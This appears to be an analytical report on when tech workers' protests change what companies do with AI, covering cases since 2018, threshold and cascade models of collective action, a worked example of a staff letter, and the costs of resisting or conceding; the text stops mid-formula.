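# When tech workers' protests change what companies do with AI: thresholds, cascades and the record since 2018

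## What tech workers have tried to change, and how a change is judged

Since the late 2010s, employees of technology companies have tried to influence whom their employers sell artificial intelligence to, how fast they develop it and how they use it in their own offices. They have written open letters, signed petitions, walked out, refused particular tasks, resigned and formed unions. Some companies dropped or changed a project afterwards, while others carried on and dismissed the organisers.

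Protest of any kind was rare in the industry before then. *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* reports a single workplace action by tech workers in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Those counts come from Collective Action in Tech, which archives such protests and is openly on the workers' side. Activity later declined, and in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine put the low point in 2024 and early 2025. They describe the organising since then as mostly about AI.

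AI was a minor grievance for most of this history. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) collected 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers from US newspapers up to March 2025. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 43 of them, AI ethics for seven and military work for another seven.

### Who the workers are

Anway defines tech workers as employees of firms that provide technology-based goods and services, which already includes far more people than programmers. Researchers design and train the models, and engineers build the products and the computing systems they run on. Other staff sell, write policy or answer customers. Contractors, often employed by outside firms, label training data and test the results.

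Tech workers in the same room can have very different terms of employment. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers at 28 US workplaces, including a contractor who earned a third of what the colleague across the desk earned for the same work. Logic, a magazine about technology, reported that contract and temporary workers made up more than half of Google's workforce in 2020.

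The gap shows in what people protest about. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found an "ethics" tag on 49.8 percent of the archive's white-collar entries and 8.6 percent of its blue-collar ones. Blue-collar workers probably aren't indifferent to ethics. Sum and colleagues found that precarious workers mostly put pay and job security first, but one data worker they interviewed was horrified at the thought of having labelled data for weapons.

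Share grants give better-paid workers a financial interest in staying and in the company's valuation. Many technology companies pay part of a salary in shares, which employees receive in instalments over several years and forfeit if they leave early. At one start-up described in the interviews, investors withdrew funding after a union drive became public. Managers then told the staff, many of whom had money in the company, that a vote for the union would probably put the company out of business.

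Workers on H-1B visas run a different risk, because losing their job can mean losing the right to stay in the US. Much of the industry's foreign workforce depends on this visa, which ties a person's immigration status to one employer. Organisers told Sum and colleagues that co-workers on these visas had to be careful about supporting a union in public.

Workers' bargaining power also depends on how easily the company can replace them. Tan says that before 2022 an engineer whose employer treated them badly could leave for another job, and companies behaved accordingly. Higher interest rates and waves of layoffs ended that. In October 2026 Microsoft offered buyouts to nearly 30 percent of its workforce (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). A general threat to leave puts little pressure on a company that will pay people to go. (Buyouts can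 also end an organising drive. One union in the interviews dissolved after the company offered every employee a payment to quit and the remaining organisers took it.) But the same company may still fear losing a pivotal worker, someone whose refusal or departure would by itself delay or stop a project. Such people are most likely to be found among researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

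### What they contest

Military and police contracts have produced the best-known disputes. Workers usually object to the customer and the use, and may be happy to build the same image-recognition software for a photo library. Disputes over surveillance often involve the same government customers, but the complaint is about the people the system would watch. Demands vary too. After the 2016 US election, more than 50 IBM engineers asked for the right to refuse work on government contracts that violated civil liberties, but the company could still have assigned other people to those contracts.

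Newer disputes concern when companies release AI models and how fast they develop the next ones. In July 2026 about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter to the US government (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). They wanted development to slow so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Appealing to the government makes sense because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

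Company lobbying is harder for employees to change. They may object to the bills their employer supports or opposes, or to the campaigns it pays for, but few engineers work on lobbying, so refusing a task achieves nothing. Protesters have to rely on embarrassing the company and threatening to leave.

Finally, workers object to AI that management imposes on them. Kerr (2026) reports in *Joyless and demoralizing* that in November 2026 current and former Microsoft employees circulated a letter against compulsory use of AI tools, which they blamed for worse morale and worse products. Kanchwala, in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*, writes that the letter also accused the company of putting AI ahead of its customers and climate commitments. Workers often combine complaints about working conditions with complaints about the ethics of a product, as they did here.

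### What each form of action costs the participant

Signing a letter or petition is the easiest way to take part and the most common. Boag and colleagues sorted 150 ethics-related actions from the archive, all from 2021 or earlier. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes.

Signing anonymously carries little risk as long as the list stays secret. Keeping it secret is hard, because organisers must check that each signer works at the company without leaving a trail for management. One engineer told Sum and colleagues that the employer's productivity software stored every keystroke, so managers could in principle look up who had typed "union". Workers who sign by name risk a manager holding it against them at the next promotion or round of layoffs.

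Refusing a task exposes a worker even more, because it means disobeying a particular manager about a particular piece of work, usually without many colleagues doing the same. In a walkout, staff leave their desks for a few hours or a day. They lose little pay, and acting in a group helps protect them. Strikers stop work for longer, or until the employer meets a demand, and lose wages throughout. Workers who resign lose their whole salary, their unvested shares and, for some, their visa.

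That order is only rough. Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare possible actions. They saw four actions at a time and picked the most and least risky, then the ones with the most and least impact. An action's score is the share of times people picked it as "most" minus the share of times they picked it as "least", and ranges from −1 to +1.

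| Action | Perceived risk | Perceived impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet resignation | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Petition or similar passive internal protest | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Refusal to build something | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Strike | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Forming a union | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Resignation in public protest | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| Disruptive workplace protest, such as a sit-in | 0.625 | 0.575 |

These are rankings, so the 0.30 for a strike does not mean a 30 percent chance of dismissal. Abdalla consulted only eight people, and only five of them rated the full set. The raters were mostly guessing about strikes, since the newspaper search found only one at the two companies in about four decades.

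Still, a couple of the scores are informative. Quiet resignation ranks as less risky than a petition, presumably because someone who has left has no reprisal to fear, although they are certain to lose the job. The raters also thought it achieved less than anything else on Abdalla's list of 37 actions. Forming a union has the highest impact score of any lawful action, but it scores only 0.025 for immediate impact, so it offers little help to someone who wants to stop a release next month.

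### Joining and giving way

Two questions run through every case. When do enough workers join? And when does the company give way?

How many workers join a protest and whether it succeeds are separate questions. Many of the *New York Times*'s software staff joined a well-organised strike on Election Day but, by Jacobin's account, failed to disrupt operations. Even a handful of protesters can succeed if they have a skill that the project cannot do without.

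Whether a worker joins a protest depends largely on that person's participation threshold, the number or share of colleagues who must join first. Whether the company gives way depends on how its disruption cost (what it loses if the protest continues) compares with its concession cost (what it loses by yielding).

### A scale of outcomes

"Success" is too loose a word for what companies do in reply. A six-part scale separates the possibilities.

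| Outcome | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| No change | Carries on as planned, whether it ignores the protesters, argues with them or disciplines them |
| Statement only | Publishes principles, holds a staff meeting or promises a review, but alters no project or policy |
| Delay | Postpones the contract, release or policy and keeps the intention |
| Partial concession | Grants part of the demand, or grants it to some people only |
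| Full concession | Does what the protesters asked, whatever reason it gives |
| Later reversal | Takes back an earlier concession, wholly or in part |

A change is judged against the demand as the protesters wrote it, so a letter with two demands can have two outcomes. The hardest distinction is between a statement and a partial concession. A workable test is to count a promise as a concession only if an outsider could tell whether the company had broken it. "We will not sell this product to police forces" meets that test, but "we will use AI responsibly" is too vague to check.

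When companies make partial concessions, they often make them to some groups of workers and not others. Both employees and contractors joined Google's 2018 walkout over sexual harassment. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration, but only for full-time workers. Forced arbitration makes staff take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

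If a company later reverses a change, this report adds the reversal to the record and keeps the earlier outcome with its date. It lists reversals separately because companies tend to concede when public attention is high, and that attention passes. Boag and colleagues pointed out that, without legislation, companies that had stopped selling face recognition to the police could start again once they no longer feared the backlash.

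Letters to governments should be judged separately, by what the government does. Any change the signers' own employers make is a different outcome.

The scale also omits a campaign's effect on later organising. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that protest over social issues made labour organising at the same company more likely six months to a year later. Even a campaign that ends in "no change" may leave behind workers who know and trust one another.

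### Why "after the letter" is not "because of the letter"

If employees publish a letter in April and the company drops the project in June, the letter may have caused the decision. But the company may already have been losing interest, and the employees may have written then because they could see managers wavering.

Other groups usually press a company to change at the same time as its workers. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists investors, business partners, competitors, industry bodies, non-profit organisations, the media and the public alongside workers as groups that can affect how a company governs AI. Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software in June 2020, two years after 500 employees had asked it to stop selling to law enforcement. By then, according to Boag and colleagues' timeline, academics had published research on the technology's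 errors, civil rights groups had campaigned against it, millions had marched over the murder of George Floyd, and IBM had left the market the day before.

A 2026 case at Meta shows how easy it is to give a petition too much credit. Meta began logging employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. The company then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes or apply for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. That looks like a partial concession to the petitioners. Later in June Meta paused the whole programme, but Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, attributes this to the programme having left sensitive data exposed. By September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into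 AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) cited both the protests and the leak.

Public statements by executives and organisers are weak evidence of whether a protest worked. Executives have a reason to deny that a petition moved them, since admitting it would invite another, and organisers have a reason to claim victories because they need them to recruit. Worker pressure can also work without leaving a public record, if managers quietly abandon a plan because they expect a revolt. Better evidence comes from internal documents written at the time of the decision, and from what rival companies did when they faced the same news and the same market without a staff protest.

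## Why people join a protest: threshold and cascade models

Since the 1970s, social scientists have modelled protest by asking how many others a person needs to see join before joining too. Most of their examples are riots and revolutions, but the models also suit open letters at work, because signing is a yes-or-no decision that gets safer as more colleagues sign. They can explain why one letter that most of the staff agree with gets a dozen signatures while another gets many in an afternoon.

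### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the percentage of the group that must join before joining seems worthwhile to that person. People with a threshold of zero, whom he called instigators, act even if nobody else does. People who would never join get a threshold of 100 percent.

A person's threshold depends on what they risk by joining as well as how strongly they object. A senior engineer who mildly dislikes a contract and has little to fear may have the same threshold as a contractor who hates it but needs the job. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than teachers with tenure would. The same person can also have a much higher threshold for a walkout than for a petition.

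To follow a protest round by round, let F(x) stand for the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) for the share that has joined by round t. If 60 percent have joined by now, the participants in the next round will be exactly the people with thresholds of 60 percent or lower. So:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The protest stops growing when a round adds nobody, that is, when r = F(r). Granovetter called this an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be stable, meaning participation returns to it after a small disturbance. It can also be a tipping point, where a few extra people send participation up to the next stable level and a few dropouts send it down.

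Suppose a group of 100 people includes one person with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. (These are head counts, which in a group of 100 are the same as percentages.) The person at 0 acts, which is enough for the person at 1. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined. Replacing the person at 1 with a second person at 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the protest now ends with one participant. The person at 0 still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first.

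Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first case as a crowd of radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker among solid citizens. Managers can misread a letter in the same way. Of two workforces with almost the same level of discontent, one can produce a single signature and the other a hundred, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how people feel.

Granovetter found a similar effect in a less contrived crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. He treated thresholds below zero as zero, kept the average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of participants rises slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100.

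Running his equation with standard deviations of 12 and 13 gives these numbers of participants, rounded to whole people:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 45 | 94 | 100 |

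After three rounds, one group has three participants and the other has six, and an observer wouldn't learn much from that difference. The wider spread of thresholds helps because it puts more people at the low end, where a protest has to start. But the narrower group has a tipping point of about nine people, so if organisers had persuaded ten to join at once, everyone else would have followed. That is a good reason to collect names privately before publishing a letter.

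Luck also affects how many people join. Suppose the thresholds in a large population are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and 100 people gather at random. The group has a 37 percent chance of containing no instigator, in which case nobody protests. It has a further 14 percent chance of containing exactly one instigator and nobody else willing to join a single protester. So about half of these gatherings end with one participant or none, although a group that matched the population exactly would end with 100. Two offices of the same company could differ this much by chance.

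Friendships can change whether a person joins, because people may give more weight to friends than to strangers. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth added them to the crowd with evenly spread thresholds in computer simulations, the most common result was a single rioter, because the people who had joined often weren't friends of those with the next-lowest thresholds.

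### Hidden opinions

Granovetter took thresholds as given, but Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derived them from private opinions and used them to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. He attributed the surprise to preference falsification, in which social or career pressure leads people to express views in public that differ from their private ones.

In his model, people choose which side to support in public. A person's private desire for change is x, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people they expect to support change openly. Backing the status quo is worth f(1−S) + N(1−x), and backing change is worth F(S) + N(x). The functions f and F are the reputational rewards for backing the status quo and change, respectively, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest. A person switches to backing change when the second sum exceeds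 the first. Someone who badly wants change will switch at a small S, and so has a low participation threshold.

The chance of affecting the outcome appears nowhere in those sums. Kuran assumed that each person, being one among very many, ignores it.

In one of Kuran's worked cases, opposition can settle at zero or at 80 percent, with a tipping point at 50 percent. In another, where the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, the tipping point is at 20 percent and the opposition can reach 100 percent. Both societies look the same from outside while visible opposition is zero. Kuran pointed out that the CIA had called Iran an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it.

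For a letter at work, the model predicts that a quiet company may be close to a large protest, and that organisers may not know this any better than managers do. Growing private anger can prepare a protest but can't start one by itself, because angry people still lose by going first. Something must also change what they expect of each other, or what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose a leaked staff survey shows that a third of employees object to a contract, and everybody therefore expects a third to sign. That would set off the cascade in Kuran's second case, where the tipping point is 20 percent, but the protest would die out in the first.

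Such a theory is hard to prove wrong after the event. A workforce that stays silent may be hiding its opinions, or it may be content. An anonymous survey taken beforehand would help tell these apart, unless staff suspect the company can trace their answers.

### Turnout as news

In Kuran's model, other people's participation mainly affects the penalty for speaking out. Participation can also change what people believe about what they are protesting against, and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann based her account of the East German revolution on this effect.

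As Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, half a million East Germans revolted in June 1953, the regime put them down by force, and the country had no more mass demonstrations until 1989. That year, the people of Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from September 25 to December 18. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann treated 42 of Leipzig's Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which each march made public some of what people had privately known about the regime.

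On this view, turnout matters relative to what people expected. A march of 10,000 is big news if everyone expected 500, but a disappointment if they expected 50,000. People also learn little from the presence of committed radicals, who would have come anyway, and more from the presence of moderates.

The same reasoning applies to names on a letter. Ten signatures from engineers who work on the project and have never signed anything before suggest that something is wrong, while fifty from colleagues who sign everything give a reader little new information. A second letter is riskier for organisers than the first, because readers will compare the totals, and a drop may convince the undecided that the problem has passed.

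Lohmann also used a small model to show how much the outcome can depend on expectations alone. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Everyone gains 1 if it falls, including those who stay home, and each person has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. A person's participation changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine revolt, so each person compares their cost with the chance of that happening.

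The model has three equilibria. In one, nobody takes part. In the other two, each person takes part with a probability of 3.6 percent or 28 percent. These probabilities imply that the chance of at least three participants is less than 1 percent in the low-turnout case and about 57 percent in the high-turnout case. The people and the range of possible costs are the same in all three equilibria, and only what people expect of each other differs.

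Lohmann built the model to answer the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who with two colleagues had argued that people protest because they overestimate their own influence. The three surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their actions would make a difference. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Opp replied that one could still learn more about the protesters from survey answers than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions.

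Lohmann's objection seems right, and it applies equally to interviews with tech workers after a successful campaign. But she acknowledged that huge turnouts are a problem for models like hers, because one person in a crowd of 300,000 has almost no chance of being decisive. The same is true of the four-thousandth person to sign a letter. Kuran's motive of not wanting to betray one's own opinion probably explains more in such cases. In a team of ten, though, an engineer can reasonably think that one more refusal will settle the matter.

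Organisers also face a problem of timing. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey describe how early participation raises hopes of success and brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, while a slow start can make the whole effort fail. Yet everyone has a reason to wait, partly to let others carry the burden and partly to see how many join. A letter may therefore fail because many of the people willing to sign it are waiting for others to sign first.

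### Knowing that others know

A worker can know that most colleagues object and still not sign, because those colleagues may not know that most of the others object too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argued that when people want to act only if others do, they need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Chwe's everyday example is the difference between copying people openly into an email and using blind copy. The recipients read the same words either way, but with blind copy they can't see who else got them. Governments exploit the same difference. After Anwar el-Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread led to riots in Egypt in 1977, the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice the change without knowing how many others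 had. Chwe argued that censors concentrate on mass meetings, flags and graffiti because everyone who sees them knows that others have seen them too.

At work, this predicts that the same complaint will have more effect in a channel all staff read than in 500 separate emails. Loud applause for a hostile question at a staff meeting can create common knowledge in seconds, while a shared page with a running list of names does so more slowly. Companies that tolerate private grumbling may therefore still want to control open channels.

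Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* also found that the classic bandwagon models, including Granovetter's, overstate how fragile collective action is. Chwe let people tell each other beforehand how many participants they would need. Granovetter's broken chain stalled because the instigator was alone and two people were each waiting to see two others sign. If those two talk, they can sign together, since each will then see the instigator and the other. That makes three names, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and all 100 end up joining.

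The conversations work best in close groups. If your friends are also friends with each other, you are more likely to know what they know. News travels more slowly through such groups than through scattered acquaintances, but the groups are better at producing common knowledge. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) describes the smallest networks sufficient for coordination as a series of stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. The links inform each stage about the earlier ones and create common knowledge within each stage. A letter's organisers might therefore seek agreement first within a small group whose members trust one another, then show that group's names to the next.

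Common knowledge can bring in people who want to sign a letter if enough others will, but not people who want the letter to succeed and would rather somebody else took the risk. Chwe called the second case a free-rider problem, and solving it means changing what people gain or lose by taking part.

### Who can see whom

Granovetter's basic equation assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead assumes that people watch only their own contacts and join when a certain fraction of those contacts have joined.

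This makes the number of contacts important. A worker who needs to see a fifth of their contacts sign will act after one signature if they have five contacts or fewer, but needs four signatures if they have 20. Watts called people who will act after a single contact "vulnerable". In a large, sparse network with one initial participant, a cascade can only begin with them. It can then become very large if the vulnerable people are well enough connected to each other, which Watts expressed as:

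Σ k(k−1) ρ(k) p(k) > z

Here p(k) is the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. The formula tests whether each link to a new person leads, on average, to more than one further link through which the protest can spread. If it does, the protest can keep growing. Watts ran the model 1,000 times on random networks of 10,000 people, and large cascades appeared in nearly the range the formula predicts.

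Suppose that everyone signs a letter once a fifth of their contacts have signed, and that contacts form at random. A single signature can then set off a large cascade only if people have, on average, between about one and just under six contacts. With fewer, the network breaks into disconnected pieces, and with more, one signer is too small a share of most people's contacts to prompt them to sign. Most office workers follow more than six colleagues, so a lone signer would rarely set off a cascade, and the letter would need a sizeable group of initial signers.

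Near the upper end of that range, most protests die out at once, but occasionally one spreads to almost the whole network, and no one can tell from how a protest starts whether it will spread. Well-connected people are no more likely than others to start these cascades, although they are much more likely to in sparser networks. Recruiting a well-connected colleague may therefore help more among scattered remote staff than in an office where everyone knows everyone.

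Watts's random networks contain few of the close-knit groups that are common in workplaces. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) addresses this difference. News and diseases can spread through a single contact, so one acquaintance is enough to carry them to another office. Risky or controversial behaviour usually needs confirmation from several people, because a single participant may be a crank or about to get into trouble. An acquaintance in another office can tell you about a protest letter, but you may not sign it until several people you know have signed.

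This kind of behaviour spreads between groups only where several people in one group know several in the next. Signatures on a risky letter should therefore cluster by team, and people in other offices may have heard about it without signing. A safe petition should spread more evenly. If nobody in the London office has signed a letter, staff there may disagree with it, or too few of them may know anyone who has signed.

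### Tests and critiques

An early test of threshold models looked at birth control in South Korea. Granovetter reports that David Dozier used records from 23 villages showing whether and when each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model predicted better than ordinary statistical methods when women's characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But some of those characteristics could not have been measured beforehand. An employer or organiser trying to predict a protest would face the same difficulty, because knowing roughly who is cautious isn't enough.

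A later critique weakens the claim that one missing person can stop a protest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) noted in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that people in nearly all earlier models followed their thresholds exactly. In their model, a person with a threshold of T percent instead joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T−L))) when L percent have already joined. A smaller m means more random behaviour.

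With m at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, somebody with a threshold of 2 percent who sees 1 percent taking part has a 45 percent chance of joining in each round. Two people were stuck at that point in Granovetter's broken chain, so it would probably not stay broken for long. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little of this randomness made outcomes more predictable and closer to what the group wanted. It could even start a protest in a group without instigators, because somebody would eventually act before their threshold was met. These effects were stronger in larger groups. The number of people who sign a letter that stays open for a week in a company of thousands should therefore depend less on the exact gaps between their thresholds than turnout did in Granovetter's crowd of 100.

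*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on tipping points. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities below about 25 percent of the group failed to change the convention, while those at about 25 percent or above won over most of the others. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

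The 25 percent figure doesn't apply to protest in general, though people now quote it as if it did. In the experiment, participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they made money by agreeing with whomever they met next. Nobody could lose a job, and no employer was trying to stop the new name from spreading. The confederates also never gave up, whereas real protesters often do. Even in the researchers' own model of the naming game, the tipping point is higher when people remember more past encounters. In the tables above, Granovetter's model produces a tipping point of nine percent in one group and none in the other. The experiment supports the idea that a small increase in a committed minority can have a large effect, but it doesn't provide a number that an organiser could use.

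Petitions are a closer comparison to tech workers' protests, and they leave complete records. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) followed more than 8,000 petitions to the British government over two years. Most growth came in bursts, and the number of signatures on the first day was a significant predictor of the final total. *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017), by the same researchers, tracked about 20,000 petitions on the government's next site hour by hour and found that a petition's outcome was practically settled within 24 hours. More than 99 percent failed to reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and about 0.1 percent reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate.

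These findings fit the models' emphasis on early joiners, but they have a simpler explanation as well. People share a new petition for a few hours and then lose interest, and this would happen even if nobody cared how many others had signed. Signing a government petition also costs almost nothing, while a worker may need several days to decide whether to put their name in front of their manager. Staff letters often spread through private conversations, too, so a slow first day probably means less than it does on a public website. (Whether the order of signatures can reveal people's thresholds at all is a question for the comparison of cases later on.)

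### A letter in a company of 1,000

An invented company shows how these models work together. It has 1,000 employees, and organisers publish a letter with a list of names that everyone can see. The staff fall into five groups:

| Number of people | When they sign |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | Whatever others do |
| 60 | Once 1.5 percent of the colleagues they can see have signed |
| 120 | Once 7.5 percent have |
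| 250 | Once 18 percent have |
| 550 | Never, if their names will be public |

The 20 organisers make up 2 percent of the staff, which is enough for the group of 60 to sign. The letter then has 80 names, or 8 percent, so the group of 120 signs. That makes 200 names, or 20 percent, so the group of 250 signs too, and the letter ends with 450 names.

Now suppose the company fires someone over an earlier protest just before the letter appears, and everyone who was waiting for others now wants one percentage point more to sign first. The group of 60 now needs 2.5 percent but sees only 2 percent, so the letter stops at 20 names, even though nobody has changed their mind about the issue.

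The effect of a dismissal depends on its timing. If the same dismissal comes after 200 people have signed, the group of 250 needs 19 percent, sees 20 percent and signs anyway. A dismissal can also make people angry enough to act. Granovetter noted that the arrival of police makes rioting riskier but may also make it more attractive to some people. If five of the 550 who would never have signed are so offended by the early dismissal that they sign at once, the letter has 25 names, exactly the 2.5 percent that the next group needs, and it eventually collects 455. Managers who dismiss someone to deter a protest can't know in advance which of these results they will get.

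Anonymity can help or hurt, depending on whether people can see the count. Suppose the organisers hide the names but publish a total that everyone trusts, and that 150 of the 550 are willing to sign anonymously once 40 percent of the staff have. The letter reaches 450 as before, the 150 join, and it ends with 600. If the organisers hide the total as well, only the 20 who needed no encouragement will sign. Everyone else is waiting for a number that nobody can see. Granovetter described the same trap among people who adopt a new practice in secret: many thresholds may have been passed without anyone knowing it. (Organisers can get around this by collecting conditional pledges, which bind people only once enough others have made them.)

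When a petition publishes the number of signers but hides their names, readers can't tell whether the signers are all habitual protesters or include the project's own engineers. People who are waiting for a particular friend to sign also can't tell whether that friend has.

A company can also reduce the number of people who sign without changing anyone's threshold, by limiting which signatures they see. Suppose it closes the staff-wide forum and takes down the list, so that people see only the signatures in their own department. There are ten departments of 100 people, with ten of the 20 organisers in each of two departments. The three conditional groups are spread evenly across all ten. In the organisers' departments, 10 percent have signed at the start, which is enough for the groups of 60 and 120. Each of these departments has 6 people from the first group and 12 from the second, so the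 share rises to 28 percent. Another 25 people then sign, making 53 in each department. Staff in the other eight departments see no signatures, so none of them sign. The letter ends with 106 names, although 450 people would have signed if they could have seen signatures from the whole company.

Staff who rarely deal with other departments may also misjudge the potential for change. In the German simulation study *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too"), societies in which people moved around less systematically underestimated the potential for political change. Over time, critics of the regime came to rate the chances of change higher than their less discontented peers did. Similarly, members of the two protesting departments see more than half of their colleagues on the list and may assume that the rest of the company feels the same.

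Management also loses information. It sees 106 names from two departments and may take the letter for a local complaint and settle it by changing managers there. It would then be unprepared when somebody later posts the full list where all 1,000 employees can read it. They would see that 10.6 percent of the staff had signed, which is enough to bring in the remaining members of the groups of 60 and 120, and those signatures would bring in the rest.

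## When a company gives way: the cost of resisting and the cost of conceding

If 450 of the invented company's 1,000 employees sign the letter, they will still be at their desks the next morning, many doing the work they object to. The letter may embarrass managers, but it hasn't yet stopped any work or driven away a customer, so its disruption cost may be well below the concession cost.

### Two costs

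The political scientist Joseph Luders used these two costs to explain why some targets of the US civil rights movement gave in and others didn't. He applied them to businesses in 2006 and extended them to politicians in a 2010 book. In *Local Struggles* (2010), he described targets weighing the two costs according to how exposed they were to the protest and what they expected third parties to do. The owner of a segregated lunch counter lost trade during a sit-in, but might lose white customers by serving black ones.

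Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders predicted:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low disruption cost | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| High disruption cost | Accommodator: gives way | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A technology company with a small contract and staff it can't replace should be an accommodator. A company whose largest customer is the army and whose protesters are easy to replace should resist. A conformer has little at stake either way and will probably do whatever other companies in the industry do.

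Companies that vacillate are harder to read, because the same company may promise a review and dismiss an organiser within weeks. A company can also weaken a protest with a promise, without giving up much. In *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, de Vogel and Sun model autocracies and find that promised reforms divide moderates, who value the promise itself, from radicals, who value only reforms that happen. Something similar happened in Northern Ireland in November 1968, when the government offered civil rights marchers a reform package without universal suffrage in local elections. The moderate groups called a truce, while a student group planned another march.

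In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) tested whether sit-ins helped desegregate lunch counters in 334 cities in the American South. Black students held sit-ins in 66 of the cities between February and mid-April 1960, and by the end of 1961 lunch counters had desegregated in 90 of the 334. Sit-ins multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five, after allowing for local civil rights organisations, white opposition and the economy. A city with a 10 percent chance of desegregating without sit-ins would have had about a 36 percent chance with them.

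Some of the details fit Luders's account. Desegregation was more likely where black residents had more money to spend and less likely where white residents had organised against it. But cities with closer ties to the national economy were no more likely to desegregate, even though their businesses should have had more to lose from bad publicity elsewhere.

Store managers were also afraid to concede alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains wouldn't desegregate unless locally owned shops joined them. Six stores in Nashville avoided this problem by desegregating at the same time. A technology company faces a similar problem if a rival will take any contract it drops, which gives organisers a reason to recruit at several companies at once.

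Turner and De Fazio object that Luders leaves out ideology and emotion. They cite William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs in 1968, who was under pressure from both civil rights marchers and loyalists, the hard-line supporters of union with Britain. Because resisting and conceding were both costly, Luders's theory predicts that he would vacillate. Instead he refused to concede and lost his cabinet post. Resistance may have served his career in other ways, since he went on to lead a loyalist association and then a party of his own. But executives also have convictions and careers, and some will spend a good deal of the company's money to avoid appearing to take orders from staff.

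### A petition and eight engineers

Put as an inequality, the prediction is that a company gives way when

D > C

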